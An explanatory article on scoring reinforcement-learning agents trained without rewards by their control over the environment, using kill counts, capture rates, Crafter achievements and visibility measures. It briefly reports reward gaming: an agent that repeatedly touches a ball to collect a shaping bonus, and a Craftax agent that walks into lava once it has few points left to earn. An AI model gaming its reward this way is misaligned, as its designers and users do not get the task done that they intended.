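# Measuring an agent's control over its environment without reward: kills, visibility and state-visitation entropy

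## Agents without rewards and the problem of scoring them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room. A numerical score called the reward usually guides the learning, and researchers also use it to measure how well the agent does. Some researchers train agents with no reward and no task, so they need another way to measure what the training achieved.

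One way to score an agent without rewards is to measure how much control it gained over its environment. Researchers can count the monsters it killed or the moving objects it kept in view, or compute the entropy of the states the environment passed through. This entropy is low when the environment keeps returning to a few states and high when it passes evenly through many. Most of the experiments behind these measures date from 2019 to 2024, but researchers were still debating in 2026 how to score an agent without a task.

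### States, observations and rewards

An agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives an observation, often an image, which it uses to choose its next action. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it learns by adjusting that rule. One run from start to finish is called an episode. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples.

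The state is the full description of the environment at one moment, including where every monster stands and how much ammunition remains. Agents seldom see all of it, a condition called partial observability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door could match many places in the maze, and each may require a different action. The agent therefore has to combine its past observations into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Partial observability matters a great deal for control because objects keep moving after they leave the agent's view.

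A reward is a number the agent receives after each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of these numbers over an episode, called the return. A reward is extrinsic if the environment's designer ties it to a task, such as one point per dead monster, and intrinsic if it is not tied to a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an intrinsic reward depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and not on hidden properties of the environment. By this definition, a bonus for seeing an unfamiliar image is intrinsic, but a bonus for an object that has come to rest out of sight is not, because the agent cannot tell that this has happened.

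### Why researchers leave the task out

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) describe writing good extrinsic rewards as expensive, slow and prone to human error, and say it gets harder as tasks get more complex. Murphy gives the example of a footballing agent whose designer adds a small reward for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch and release the ball repeatedly for the whole game, without trying to win. A reward with no such loophole can still be useless for learning if it is zero almost everywhere, because an agent that never happens to reach the goal gets no reward to learn from.

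A more ambitious reason is to prepare an agent for many tasks. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang et al., 2021) argues that a generalist agent should come to understand its environment before it is given an objective, so that it can later use what it has learned for many purposes. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) similarly argues that the main function of intrinsic motivation is to build a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the outcomes of actions and lets an agent take on a new task with little or no practice. Animals are the usual precedent. Belikov remarks that nature defines no reward function for an organism, and that evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences instead.

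Researchers disagree about what to reward in place of a task. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that seek novelty from methods that emphasise influence over the environment. The second group includes empowerment, which rewards an agent for having actions that make a large difference to future states, and surprise minimisation, which rewards it for keeping its world predictable. Their own method seeks novelty by rewarding the agent for visiting states from which the future is hard to predict. These aims can conflict. For example, an agent that seeks novelty has reason to leave a quiet room where one that minimises surprise would stay.

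### How to say whether it worked

Researchers can score an agent trained on a task by its return, but without a task, the only score training produces is a curve of intrinsic reward. A rising curve shows only that the learning algorithm increased that reward. The curves of agents with different intrinsic rewards can't be compared directly because they are in different units.

The game's own score is also of limited use for evaluating these agents. Matusch and colleagues point out that most environments come with a single predefined task, which limits the conclusions we can draw about an agent's behaviour in general. One of their environments is a version of Minecraft that gives points for collecting wood. An agent that only explored the landscape would score zero, the same as an agent that stood still.

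A common substitute is state coverage, the number or spread of states the agent reached. Mohamed and colleagues report it for simulated robots in mazes, for manipulation tasks and for Craftax, a Minecraft-like survival game. Keller and colleagues consider coverage a useful proxy, but one that does not by itself specify what an agent should learn about its world. They judge 24 intrinsic objectives by letting each agent explore without a task and then testing how well its world model supports control in locomotion, manipulation and gaming tasks.

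This is a good test of how useful the experience was, but it reintroduces tasks and doesn't show what the agent did to its surroundings. An agent could learn a fair amount about how a box bounces by standing in a corner and watching it, so a researcher has to measure control separately to show that the agent controlled the box.

### The training signal and the metric

An evaluation metric is a quantity that the researcher computes to judge behaviour, and the agent does not need to see it. The researcher can therefore compute it from anything in the simulator, including the exact position of an object that the agent has never looked at. Belikov's definition does not allow this for an intrinsic reward.

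It is tempting to skip this step and judge the agent by the quantity it trained on. Suppose that quantity is how predictable the agent's observations are. The agent finds an empty room, stays there, and sees the same blank wall at every step. Its observations are now perfectly predictable. If the researcher then offers predictability of observations as the measure of control, the agent turns out to have perfect control over an environment that it hasn't touched. Training pushed the number up because pushing it up was the whole point of training, and it would have done so whether or not the number had anything to do with control. This is why using one quantity for both purposes is circular. (It is harmless if the question is merely whether the learning algorithm can optimise the quantity. That is a question about the algorithm, though, and the answer says nothing about control.)

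Scoring agents on a quantity that one of them was trained to maximize also makes comparisons unfair, because that agent has an advantage over the others. A less obvious version of the problem arises when the quantity is computed from a learned model. If the model has no variable for a particle in the far corner, the agent has no uncertainty about that particle. It therefore receives a high reward for being certain, and if the researcher also measures certainty with the same model, the omission raises its score too. Rhinehart and colleagues note the training part of this problem, which is that an agent has no incentive to control objects whose existence its model fails to capture.

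Matusch and colleagues avoid this circularity by comparing agents on intrinsic quantities that none of them had optimised. They took agents that had learned from game scores, agents that had learned from curiosity rewards, one that pressed buttons at random and one that did nothing. They recorded what each agent saw and did, then calculated the quantities from the recordings.

Rhinehart and colleagues train their agents on signals from inside a learned model, but judge them by events in the simulator and by the true positions of the moving objects. When a game had its own score, they withheld it from every agent with an intrinsic reward. The training signal and the metrics are not fully separate, though. One metric is the entropy of the objects' true positions, which is closely related to what their main method trains the agent to lower, an entropy over its own estimate of the state. Counts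 of kills and captures are less closely related to the training signal, which is a good reason to report them too.

### What a measure of control should capture

Very different numbers could be taken as measures of control, so it helps to set requirements before comparing them. The agent should have made a difference, it should have done so reliably, and the effect should have extended beyond its own body and field of view.

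Many things in an environment change without any help from the agent. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives falling leaves and traffic as examples, and includes test environments with this kind of change. In one of them, the agent sees a pair of digit images and can raise or lower the value of either digit, but chance decides which specimen of that digit appears. With 60,000 specimens for each position, there are 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but the agent can choose among only 100 combinations of digit values. A measure based only on change on the screen would credit the agent with billions of outcomes it did not select.

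A raw score is rarely enough to judge an agent. An agent that shoots at random in a room full of monsters will sometimes kill one, so a researcher can't tell whether five kills show skill without also running a random agent for comparison.

Reliability is separate from the size of an agent's effect, because an agent can change a lot without controlling anything. Someone who kicks over a table moves all the cups but has very little control over where each one lands. Keller and colleagues include reliability in their definition of competency, the ability to produce "reliably distinguishable outcomes" through behaviour. Rhinehart and colleagues describe how an agent rewarded for gaining information can lack this reliability, since it may set off chaotic events whose results it only partly understands. It then learns more than it would have by standing still, but also becomes less certain about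 the world. The measurement must also rule out luck, which takes many episodes with different starting positions.

Reach is required because an agent's own position is part of the state. In an empty grid, an agent that can step in four directions fully controls its position, so it reliably changes the state with every step. Without this requirement, any agent that can move would count as a master of its environment. Sutton and Barto similarly require that goals lie outside the agent's direct control.

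A limited field of view creates a subtler scoring problem. Rhinehart and colleagues imagine an agent outdoors with a goat wandering nearby. An agent rewarded for a predictable next observation can go wherever little happens and leave the goat to roam unseen. An agent rewarded for being certain about the state of the world has a reason to find and watch the goat, but no reason to prevent movements it can predict. An agent rewarded for a state that is both known and unchanging has a reason to build a fence around the goat. Avoiding the goat and watching it can both produce orderly statistics, but only the fence changes where the goat goes.

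The three requirements leave open whether control means keeping things still. A fence satisfies them, but so would the ability to send the goat left or right at will. The test environments that Rhinehart and colleagues chose strongly favor keeping things still.

### Three test environments

Rhinehart and colleagues wanted environments in which the agent receives images, sees only part of its surroundings, and can affect the things that move. In many standard benchmarks the agent can see almost everything, so they built some environments and used existing ones that met these criteria.

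**TwoRoom** is a flat grid divided by a wall down the middle. The left room, called the dark room, is empty. The right room holds moving particles that bounce off the walls but not off each other. The agent can step left, right, up or down, do nothing, or "tag", which permanently stops a particle within its view. The normal version is 5 by 5 cells with 2 particles, and the agent sees a 3 by 3 patch around itself. The large version is 15 by 15 cells with 5 particles and a 5 by 5 patch. The large version is harder not only because it is bigger but also because the agent sees a smaller share of the grid, at most 11% compared with 36% in the normal version. Every episode lasts 100 steps and starts with the particles at random positions in the right room. Control here means finding the particles and stopping them, but the agent can also avoid them by staying in the dark room.

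**DefendTheCenter** comes from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the player stands at the centre of a large circular arena, and five monsters appear along the wall. They can hurt the player only at close range, and a single shot kills them. Dead monsters come back after a while, and ammunition is limited, so the player eventually dies. The game gives one point for each kill and takes one away for dying. Because this score is nearly a count of kills, an agent trained on it would be trained on the same metric the researchers use to evaluate it.

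The agent cannot walk; it can only turn left, turn right or shoot. It sees the arena through a limited field of view, as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. It has no action for doing nothing, so to keep facing the same way it has to shoot or turn back and forth. ViZDoom's default time limit is 2,100 tics, the game's unit of time; Rhinehart and colleagues used episodes of 500 steps. Unlike in TwoRoom, where a tagged particle stays put for good, a cleared part of the arena doesn't stay clear because monsters return, so the agent has to keep working to maintain its control.

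**OneRoomCapture3D** puts the agent in a large room with one bouncing box. It uses MiniWorld, a toolkit for simple 3D environments, and the agent sees the room through a perspective camera at 64 by 64 pixels. The agent can move forward or backward, turn 20 degrees to either side, or tag. Looking all the way around the room takes 18 of the 150 steps in an episode, and the box keeps moving during that time. If the agent is close enough when it tags the box, the box freezes and changes from yellow to purple. The agent can also pin the box against a wall with its body. A pinned box keeps bouncing in the gap between the wall and the agent, so the agent can capture the box without stopping it.

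## Counting outcomes: kills, locks, captures and achievements

The simplest way to measure control is to count something the agent did. The researcher picks an event, such as the death of a monster, and runs the trained agent for many episodes. A program checks the simulator's true state for the event, and the researcher averages the totals over the episodes.

### Three counts

Rhinehart and colleagues chose one count for each environment. In DefendTheCenter, it is the number of monsters the agent has killed by the end of the episode. In TwoRoom, it is the fraction of particles the agent has locked with the tag action. In OneRoomCapture3D, it is the fraction of time the box spends captured, whether the agent has frozen it or is only pinning it against a wall. They averaged each count over 150 episodes, 50 for each of three separately trained copies of an agent.

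The three counts change differently over time. The kill count never falls, even though the monsters come back, so an agent with 20 kills may end the episode facing five live monsters. Locks are permanent, and an agent that has locked every particle has nothing left to do. A capture by pinning lasts only as long as the agent stays in the way.

The definition of the lock count leaves open whether to take the fraction of locked particles at the end of the episode or average it over all the steps. The two results can differ a lot. Suppose an agent in the large TwoRoom locks its five particles at steps 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 of a 100-step episode. The fraction at the end is 100%. But the particles spent 90, 80, 60, 40 and 10 steps locked, which is 280 out of a possible 500, so the average over time is 56%.

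### The kill count and the game's own score

A kill count in DefendTheCenter is not a neutral record of what the agent did to its environment, because the scenario's score rewards kills. The score is K − D, where K is the number of kills and D is 1 if the player dies and 0 if it survives. The scenario's stated purpose in ViZDoom is to teach the agent that "killing the monsters is GOOD".

Average kills and average score therefore differ only by the share of episodes that end in death. An agent that averages ten kills and dies in 40% of its episodes has an average score of 9.6. The two measures can rank two agents differently only if the agents' average kills are less than one apart. Rhinehart and colleagues report both, but the score adds hardly any evidence beyond the kill count.

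Ammunition limits both. According to *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025), the player gets 26 rounds and can't pick up more, so a full game that ends in death scores between −1 and 25. The game doesn't deduct points for a wasted shot, but careless shooting uses up the ammunition. An agent that chooses among its three actions at random will press the trigger about 167 times in 500 steps, far more often than 26 rounds allow. *Player-1* (2026), which includes the scenario in a set of ten ViZDoom maps, still lists the same scoring rule.

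So the kill count depends on a task, even though the agent didn't know about it. If an agent that never received a point for a kill learns to shoot monsters, its intrinsic reward must have led it to do so, unless a random agent would have killed as many. The kill count is therefore evidence about the intrinsic reward, but much weaker evidence about control in general, because the researcher has only measured control over the one outcome that the game's designers had already marked as success.

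I think TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D have this problem too, perhaps to a slightly lesser degree, even though they have no published score.

The oracle policies in both environments are short scripts that find the nearest moving object and freeze it, which amounts to a task. The researchers also gave the agent a tag action whose only use is to produce the event they count. In all three environments, they train the agent without a task but evaluate it on one.

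### Hidden scores across many games

The same method works for any game with a score. Researchers hide the score from the agent during training and check it afterwards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, training agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They rewarded the agents for curiosity: each agent predicted the consequences of its actions and received more reward when its prediction error was larger.

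The best version of the curious agent collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and a simpler version did so in 70%. If curiosity made no difference, we would expect about 50%. These percentages don't measure margins, so barely beating random play in a game counts as much as learning to play it well. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent could do worse than random.

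*Breakout* shows why a curious agent might score points. The player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and gives points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns curiosity reward for the same actions that score points. If the agent loses all its lives, the wall resets to a pattern it has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers guide players in a way that happens to suit curiosity. If so, a high hidden score partly reflects how people design games.

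Burda and colleagues point out that even when the score is hidden, the signal that an episode has ended can leak information about the reward. In *Breakout*, an agent rewarded only with one point for each step it stays alive will reach a high score, because it has to hit the ball to stay alive. They therefore removed the signal, so that death was just another transition, which the agent had reason to avoid only if what followed was predictable.

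In two of Burda and colleagues' environments, the game's own measure could not show how well the agent had learned. One was a simulated four-legged robot on a racetrack, where the standard reward measures progress along the track. A robot driven by curiosity could learn to walk well but go sideways and earn nothing. The other was two-player *Pong* with curiosity controlling both paddles, where a point for one side is a point against the other. Burda and colleagues reported episode length instead, which grew as the rallies got longer. Episode length then jumped just as the agent lost control of the game, because the rallies had lasted so long that the emulator broke, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agent's actions.

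### Counting interactions

When a game has no useful score, a researcher can count contacts with objects. Burda and colleagues built a juggling environment with one paddle and two balls, and counted bounces as a proxy for interaction. The agent learned to intercept and strike the balls when they came near. A bounce count is closer to measuring control than a count of places visited, since it involves something other than the agent's own body. But it doesn't measure whether the agent can choose where the ball goes, because 50 hits in random directions count the same as 50 aimed ones.

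Mohamed and colleagues use a different count for a robot arm that can pick up a cube and move it between bins. They divide space into small cells and count how many different cells the cube has occupied. An advantage over counting the arm's positions is that waving the arm in empty air doesn't raise the count. However, the count favours variety over precision. An arm that knocks the cube through 30 cells scores 30, while one that repeatedly places it exactly in the right bin along the same path adds nothing after the first trip.

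Counting distinct positions also reverses the preference built into the lock and capture counts. An agent that freezes an object on the first step and keeps it there would get nearly full marks in OneRoomCapture3D, but a score of one under a count of distinct positions. Neither count is wrong, but choosing between them requires deciding whether control means keeping things still.

### Achievements in Crafter

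A single event is a narrow test, and one remedy is to count many kinds of event. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, fight off monsters, gather materials and make tools, in a new world each episode. Hafner defined 22 achievements, including collecting wood, defeating a zombie and making an iron pickaxe. Some depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace.

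The success rate of an achievement is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. Hafner combines the 22 rates, written s₁ to s₂₂, into a score:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

The score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. It rises most when an agent does something new. For an agent with a score of 10%, raising the diamond rate from 0% to 1% lifts the score to about 10.35%, while raising the wood rate from 90% to 95% lifts it only to about 10.03%.

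Crafter's benchmarks with and without rewards use the same achievements. The reward is one point the first time the agent unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus or minus a tenth of a point for each health point gained or lost. For agents without rewards, the achievements are another game score hidden from the agent, though a much more varied one than kills.

Hafner gave each agent a million steps. Among the agents without rewards, Plan2Explore, which seeks experience that will improve its world model, scored 2.1%. RND, which seeks unfamiliar images, scored 2.0%, and a random agent scored 1.6%. The best agent with rewards scored 10.0%.

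The gap between curious and random agents is small, and it depends heavily on one achievement, Wake Up, which requires only that the agent sleep and wake again. The random agent does this in 93.6% of its episodes, compared with 73% for the expert human players Hafner recorded. The table shows the score recalculated without Wake Up from Hafner's published success rates, along with the average number of achievements per episode, which is the sum of all 22 rates.

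| Agent | Wake Up rate | Score | Score without Wake Up | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| RND | 7.8% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| Plan2Explore | 47.8% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.1 |

RND overtakes Plan2Explore if Wake Up is left out, and the random agent comes first if the success rates are simply summed. These differences are too small to show much about which curious agent is better, but they illustrate how much the ranking depends on which events are counted and how they are combined. Mohamed and colleagues use the sum of the success rates to judge agents without task reward in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. By that measure their method beats RND, two other exploration methods and a random agent, but their sums can't be compared with Hafner's scores.

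*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports four measures of achievement: the average share of achievements an agent unlocks per episode, the share it unlocks at least once over all episodes, how completely it works through the easier levels of the achievement tree, and how deep into the tree it gets. A fifth measure is the share of the map it visits. The first two can differ widely, because an agent that collects a diamond once in 1,000 episodes gets full credit for it in the overall share but a thousandth of that in the average. Agents trained on a reward tailored to the game beat those with intrinsic rewards on most of the five measures. Lidayan and colleagues note that the average share is the measure most similar to that reward, so that comparison favours the rewarded agents.

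Progress since 2021 has been much clearer for agents that receive the reward. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) reports the first agent to surpass the reward of expert human players in Craftax-Classic. The agent in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches 72.5% of the maximum return after a million steps, compared with 65.0% for the experts. The agent's score is only 35.6%, compared with 50.5% for the experts. Part of the reason is that the score covers all of training, including the agent's early episodes, while the return covers only the end. The human players had hours of practice before Hafner recorded them. The agent in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores 29.6% with five million steps and guidance from a language model. These figures don't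 show how far an agent would get without the reward.

### Where counts mislead

A count with a maximum doesn't distinguish between agents that reach it. If one agent in the normal version of TwoRoom locks both particles by step 10 and another takes until step 90, both finish on 100%, although the first kept the room still for nine times as long. Averaging over time would separate them, but it wouldn't help in DefendTheCenter, where ammunition limits every agent to 26 kills.

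Some events also happen without the agent. Suppose that in one room the box gets stuck in a corner by itself half of the time, and the researcher counts this as a capture. An agent with a capture rate of 60% has added only 10 percentage points. In another room, where the box never stops by itself, an agent with a rate of 30% has added all 30. Ranking the agents by raw rate would put them in the wrong order. The Wake Up achievement is a real example of an event that can happen without the agent's doing, though an unusual one because it happens inside the agent. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, describe it as "purely internal". Such an achievement is weak evidence of control over the surroundings, even when the agent earns it on purpose.

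Agents that behave differently can have the same average capture rate. One agent might freeze the box halfway through every episode, while another freezes it immediately in half of its episodes and never finds it in the rest. Both have a capture rate of 50%, but only the first is reliable. Reporting the spread across episodes as well as the mean would show this difference. It would not distinguish an agent that freezes the box from one that pins it, because both are counted as the same event.

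Naderi and colleagues found a more dramatic example in Craftax-Classic, where they trained an agent with the game's reward. After 10 billion steps, it was unlocking most of the achievements, but it ended 69% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. The figure was 78% for episodes in which it had collected a diamond. By then it had few points left to earn and stood to lose points as its health fell, while dying in lava carried no penalty. When the researchers added a two-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest achievements. Achievements count once per episode, so an agent that unlocks 20 and then walks into lava gets the same total as one that unlocks 20 and survives for thousands more steps.

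Event counts miss any control that doesn't trigger one of the chosen events, and this is their hardest failure to notice. Hafner trained an agent with rewards for 50 million steps and saw it dig tunnels, build bridges across lakes and close off caves with stones to keep zombies out at night. A sealed cave is one of the game's clearest cases of control, since the agent has decided what can reach it. But the only relevant achievement is Place Stone, which counts once per episode, so a finished shelter earns the same as a single stone placed in a field. Adding an achievement for shelters would fix this case, but only because someone watched the agent build them. Similarly, an agent that finds every monster and follows it closely without shooting has a kill count of zero, the same as an agent that never finds one.

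## Visibility: how much of the environment the agent keeps in view

Visibility is the number or share of dynamic objects (things that move or change by themselves) in the agent's field of view, averaged over time. It distinguishes an agent that watches monsters from one that never finds them. Rhinehart and colleagues report it alongside the outcome counts in all three of their environments.

### Three versions of the measure

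At each step t, the researcher records for each object i whether it is in view, writing m = 1 if it is and m = 0 if it isn't. Over T steps, the average number of objects in view is

$$V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{t,i}$$

and dividing V by the number of objects, N, gives the average share in view. Rhinehart and colleagues use the share of particles for TwoRoom, the number of monsters for DefendTheCenter and the share of time the box is visible for OneRoomCapture3D. With a single box, all of these come to the same thing.

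Suppose an agent in the large TwoRoom sees two of the five particles for 30 steps, one for 50 steps and none for the last 20. That is 110 sightings in 100 steps, an average of 1.1 particles per step, or 22% of the five. An agent that follows one particle for the whole episode and never sees the other four averages 20%. Because these averages are so close, a researcher who wants to distinguish the two agents should also count how many different particles each one saw.

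The highest possible visibility depends on the environment. An agent can keep a single box in view all the time by following it. Five particles scattered over a room of the large TwoRoom will rarely fit into a 5-by-5-cell patch, so even an excellent agent stays far below 100%.

### What the researcher has to know

In TwoRoom, the researcher needs only the positions of the agent and the particles to tell which particles are in view. In the large version, a particle is within the agent's patch if it is at most two rows and two columns away. In a 3D environment, the researcher also needs the agent's heading and the width of its view. If the view is 90 degrees wide, a monster is inside it when it is no more than 45 degrees to either side of centre.

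An object inside the field of view can still be hidden behind something. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) distinguishes this problem, occlusion, from that of tracking objects that leave the screen, as enemies do in Crafter. Nothing in OneRoomCapture3D can block the agent's view of the box, but in DefendTheCenter one monster can stand in front of another. When that happens, counting visible monsters by angle alone gives too high a number.

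Counting an object's pixels measures its visibility without geometric calculations. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, put a magenta ball into an arena with black walls and counted the ball's pixels in the images the agent had stored. Hidden parts of an object contribute no pixels, so the count accounts for occlusion. However, a ball at half the distance fills about four times as many pixels, so a higher count can mean either that the agent looked at the ball more or that it moved closer.

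Outside a simulator, the rules of the experiment can distort average visibility. The robot in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) learns to put a ball into a goal. It receives a flag for whether the ball is visible, which it uses to estimate the ball's position. An episode ends if the ball stays out of sight for too long. This rule is sensible for training, but it would inflate a visibility measure based on averaging the flag, because it cuts short the periods when the robot has lost the ball.

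### Four combinations of looking and acting

Visibility measures information gathering. The agent's last sighting of a moving object soon goes out of date, and the simplest way to update it is to keep looking. But a ceiling camera could keep every object in view without controlling any of them. Visibility is therefore much more informative about control when read alongside an outcome count.

| | Few kills, locks or captures | Many kills, locks or captures |
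|---|---|---|
| **High visibility** | Watching | Watching and acting |
| **Low visibility** | Hiding, or failing to find anything | Acting, then looking away |

Rhinehart and colleagues saw an agent trained for information gain watch a nearby monster without shooting it. They trained their "niche creation" agent to keep its beliefs familiar, and it tended to shoot the monsters in front of it and then face the area it had cleared.

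Low values of both measures are ambiguous. The agent may be avoiding the objects, for instance by staying in TwoRoom's empty room, or it may be bad at finding them. Comparing it with a random agent helps distinguish the two. An agent that avoids objects should see fewer than the random agent does, while one that is bad at finding them should see about as many.

Low visibility with a high outcome count may not be a fault, because an agent that has frozen the box already knows where it will be. *LEAP* (2026) provides some evidence that agents stop looking when they have nothing to find out. It reports where a four-legged robot, trained to walk to a goal, pointed its steerable camera over 10,000 episodes for each version of the robot. The version that had to build its own map used the camera to survey the goal and the terrain. Another version had the same control over the camera but received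 an accurate map, and let the camera drift into a corner of its range. These robots had a task, so curious agents might behave differently.

High values of both measures also need careful interpretation. Locked particles still count toward visibility, so an agent can lock one and stand next to it for the rest of the episode, scoring at every step while learning nothing new. Counting moving and stopped particles separately would solve this.

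### Why the number of monsters in view can mislead

In DefendTheCenter, kills lower visibility, because each one removes a monster the agent could have seen. Suppose, for illustration, that five monsters are alive and the agent sees a quarter of the circle. If it faces a random direction, each monster has a one in four chance of being in view, so the agent sees 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 monsters on average. After it kills three of them, and before they come back, it sees 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The average has fallen by 60%, although the agent looks around just as much as before.

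A second agent might kill nothing but keep turning away, so that each of the five monsters is in view only a tenth of the time. It also sees 0.5 monsters on average, so the raw number is the same for an agent that has cleared most of the arena and one that avoids looking at the monsters.

Dividing the number of monsters in view by the number alive distinguishes the two agents. The first agent sees 25% of the living monsters both before and after its kills, and the second sees 10%. The share in view therefore measures how much an agent sees separately from how much it kills, which the kill count measures.

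The visibility calculation has to account for changes in the number of monsters alive. Suppose an agent spends half an episode with five monsters alive, seeing 25% of them, and the other half with one monster alive, which it watches constantly. Averaging the share in view over all steps gives each step equal weight and yields 62.5%. Dividing the average number in view, 1.125, by the average number alive, 3, gives every living monster equal weight at each step and yields 37.5%. Either method is defensible, but a researcher has to state which one they used. With the first, they also have to leave out steps with no monsters alive, where the share is undefined.

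### What curious agents look at

Researchers were measuring how much curious agents attend to objects well before 2021. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room with one or two objects. The agent had a world model and a self-model, which learned to predict the world model's errors. The agent favoured actions for which the self-model predicted large errors.

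Their measure was stricter than visibility because an object counted only if it was in view and within two metres, where the agent could push or turn it. In the experiments with one object, this was true in 0.4% of frames for an agent acting at random, 12.8% for a curious agent whose world model predicted a compressed version of the next image, and 61.1% for a curious agent whose world model inferred which action had led from one image to the next.

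The 61.1% is impressive, but the agent's design favored this measure. With one object in the room, the self-model predicted only whether the error would exceed a single threshold, which Haber and colleagues tuned for object attention. Nearly all the errors from the agent's own movement early in training fell below the threshold, and nearly all the errors from playing with an object fell above it, so seeking errors above the threshold was quite close to seeking objects. Haber and colleagues found that the exact threshold mattered little as long as it separated these two kinds of error. The result shows that an agent can learn to find objects and stay near them without a task, but it's weaker evidence that curiosity generally leads to this behavior.

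*Baby Sophia* (2025) gives a simulated infant intrinsic reward for detecting its own hands in its field of view, so the time its hands spend in view only shows how well the training worked. Hands are also part of the agent's body, and seeing them doesn't show control over anything else.

Visibility measures an agent's opportunity to gather information, but more time with objects did not always mean more learning. Haber and colleagues trained another curious agent with the image-processing part of its world model frozen at random values. It had an object within reach in 47.9% of frames, but identified the force applied to an object with only 33.1% accuracy on held-out examples. The agent that had an object within reach in 12.8% of frames reached 45.1% accuracy.

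An agent can also waste its view by looking at the wrong things. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) fixed an agent to the centre of a room, where it could only turn. Each quarter of the room held spheres with a different kind of behaviour, and the agent could see at most one kind at a time. Some spheres stood still, moved back and forth or moved at random. Others were "animate" and, for example, chased each other or hid when the agent stared at them. The measure was the number of steps with an animate sphere in view divided by the number with a randomly moving one in view.

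Kim and colleagues tested eight animate behaviours, including in a room where one quarter held the animate behaviour and the other three held random movement. They counted an agent as fixated on the random movement if its ratio was more than two standard deviations below that of an agent turning at random. An agent rewarded for large prediction errors fixated in all eight cases, an agent rewarded for disagreement among several world models in seven, and the novelty-seeking RND in four. The agent they proposed, which never fixated, was rewarded for learning progress, the improvement of its world model over a running average of earlier versions.

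A plain count of moving things in view would have been a poor way to find this difference, because every quarter of that room held something moving. The ratio's weakness is that it ignores the total. It is 3 for 30 steps of animate movement against 10 of random movement, and also for 300 against 100.

Where the agents looked mattered for what they learned. In the room with three sources of random movement, the error-seeking agent ended with a worse model of the animate spheres than the agent turning at random. For much of the training, statistical models predicted an agent's final accuracy better using only the record of where it had looked than using its accuracy so far. Kim and colleagues also tracked the eyes of twelve adults watching small robots. The adults preferred animate movement too, though Kim and colleagues call this pilot too limited for firm conclusions.

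The same reward did much worse when the agent could do more than turn. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader et al., 2023) gave a virtual infant arms, a 120-degree view and a room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant could start a game by pointing at a ball or at the caregiver. The agent rewarded for learning progress started a game in 14% of episodes, compared with 39% for a random agent and 91% for RND.

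Doyle and colleagues scored attention out of 100 by how evenly the infant divided its time among the different sets of objects it could have in view. The random agent scored 62, the learning-progress agent 74, RND 93 and the disagreement agent 95. The score measures variety, so an infant that stared at the caregiver all day would have perfect visibility of the caregiver but score near zero. In a throwing game, they also counted looking at the caregiver during a throw as participation, so an agent could score well for participation just by watching. Another game required the infant to hit the ball.

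Researchers have begun to take similar measurements on physical robots. *COOL* (2026) describes a curious robot that decides whether to stay in a room or move to another, and evaluates it on 15 synthetic office logs. One metric is the number of changes that happen while the robot is in the room, and another divides this number by how often the robot moves, so extra moves lower the score. A third, recall, is the share of changes in the robot's presence that it detects. Recall excludes changes in other rooms, so a robot that sits in a quiet office and notices the only change there has a recall of 100%, even if it misses twenty changes in the kitchen. In a trial in a real kitchen and three offices, the robot spent more time in the rooms where people were active.

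### Seeing without touching

The magenta ball experiment provides the clearest evidence that how much an agent looks at an object can differ from how much it acts on it. Kauvar and colleagues let agents explore the empty arena for 500,000 steps before the ball appeared. They compared Plan2Explore with a version that trained its world model more often on memories that were new or hard to predict. Neither had a task, and both could move the ball by bumping into it.

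For the first 50,000 steps after the ball appeared, the two agents saw it about the same amount. The modified agent touched it for the fifth time after about 50,000 steps, but the original took about 370,000. By then the original had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps and still struggled to represent it in its world model. Measuring only visibility during those first 50,000 steps would have suggested that the agents were equally engaged with the ball.

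The pixel counts diverged later, as the modified agent began to interact with the ball sooner. Visibility can therefore rise because an agent has started to act, just as it can fall because the agent has killed what it was looking at.

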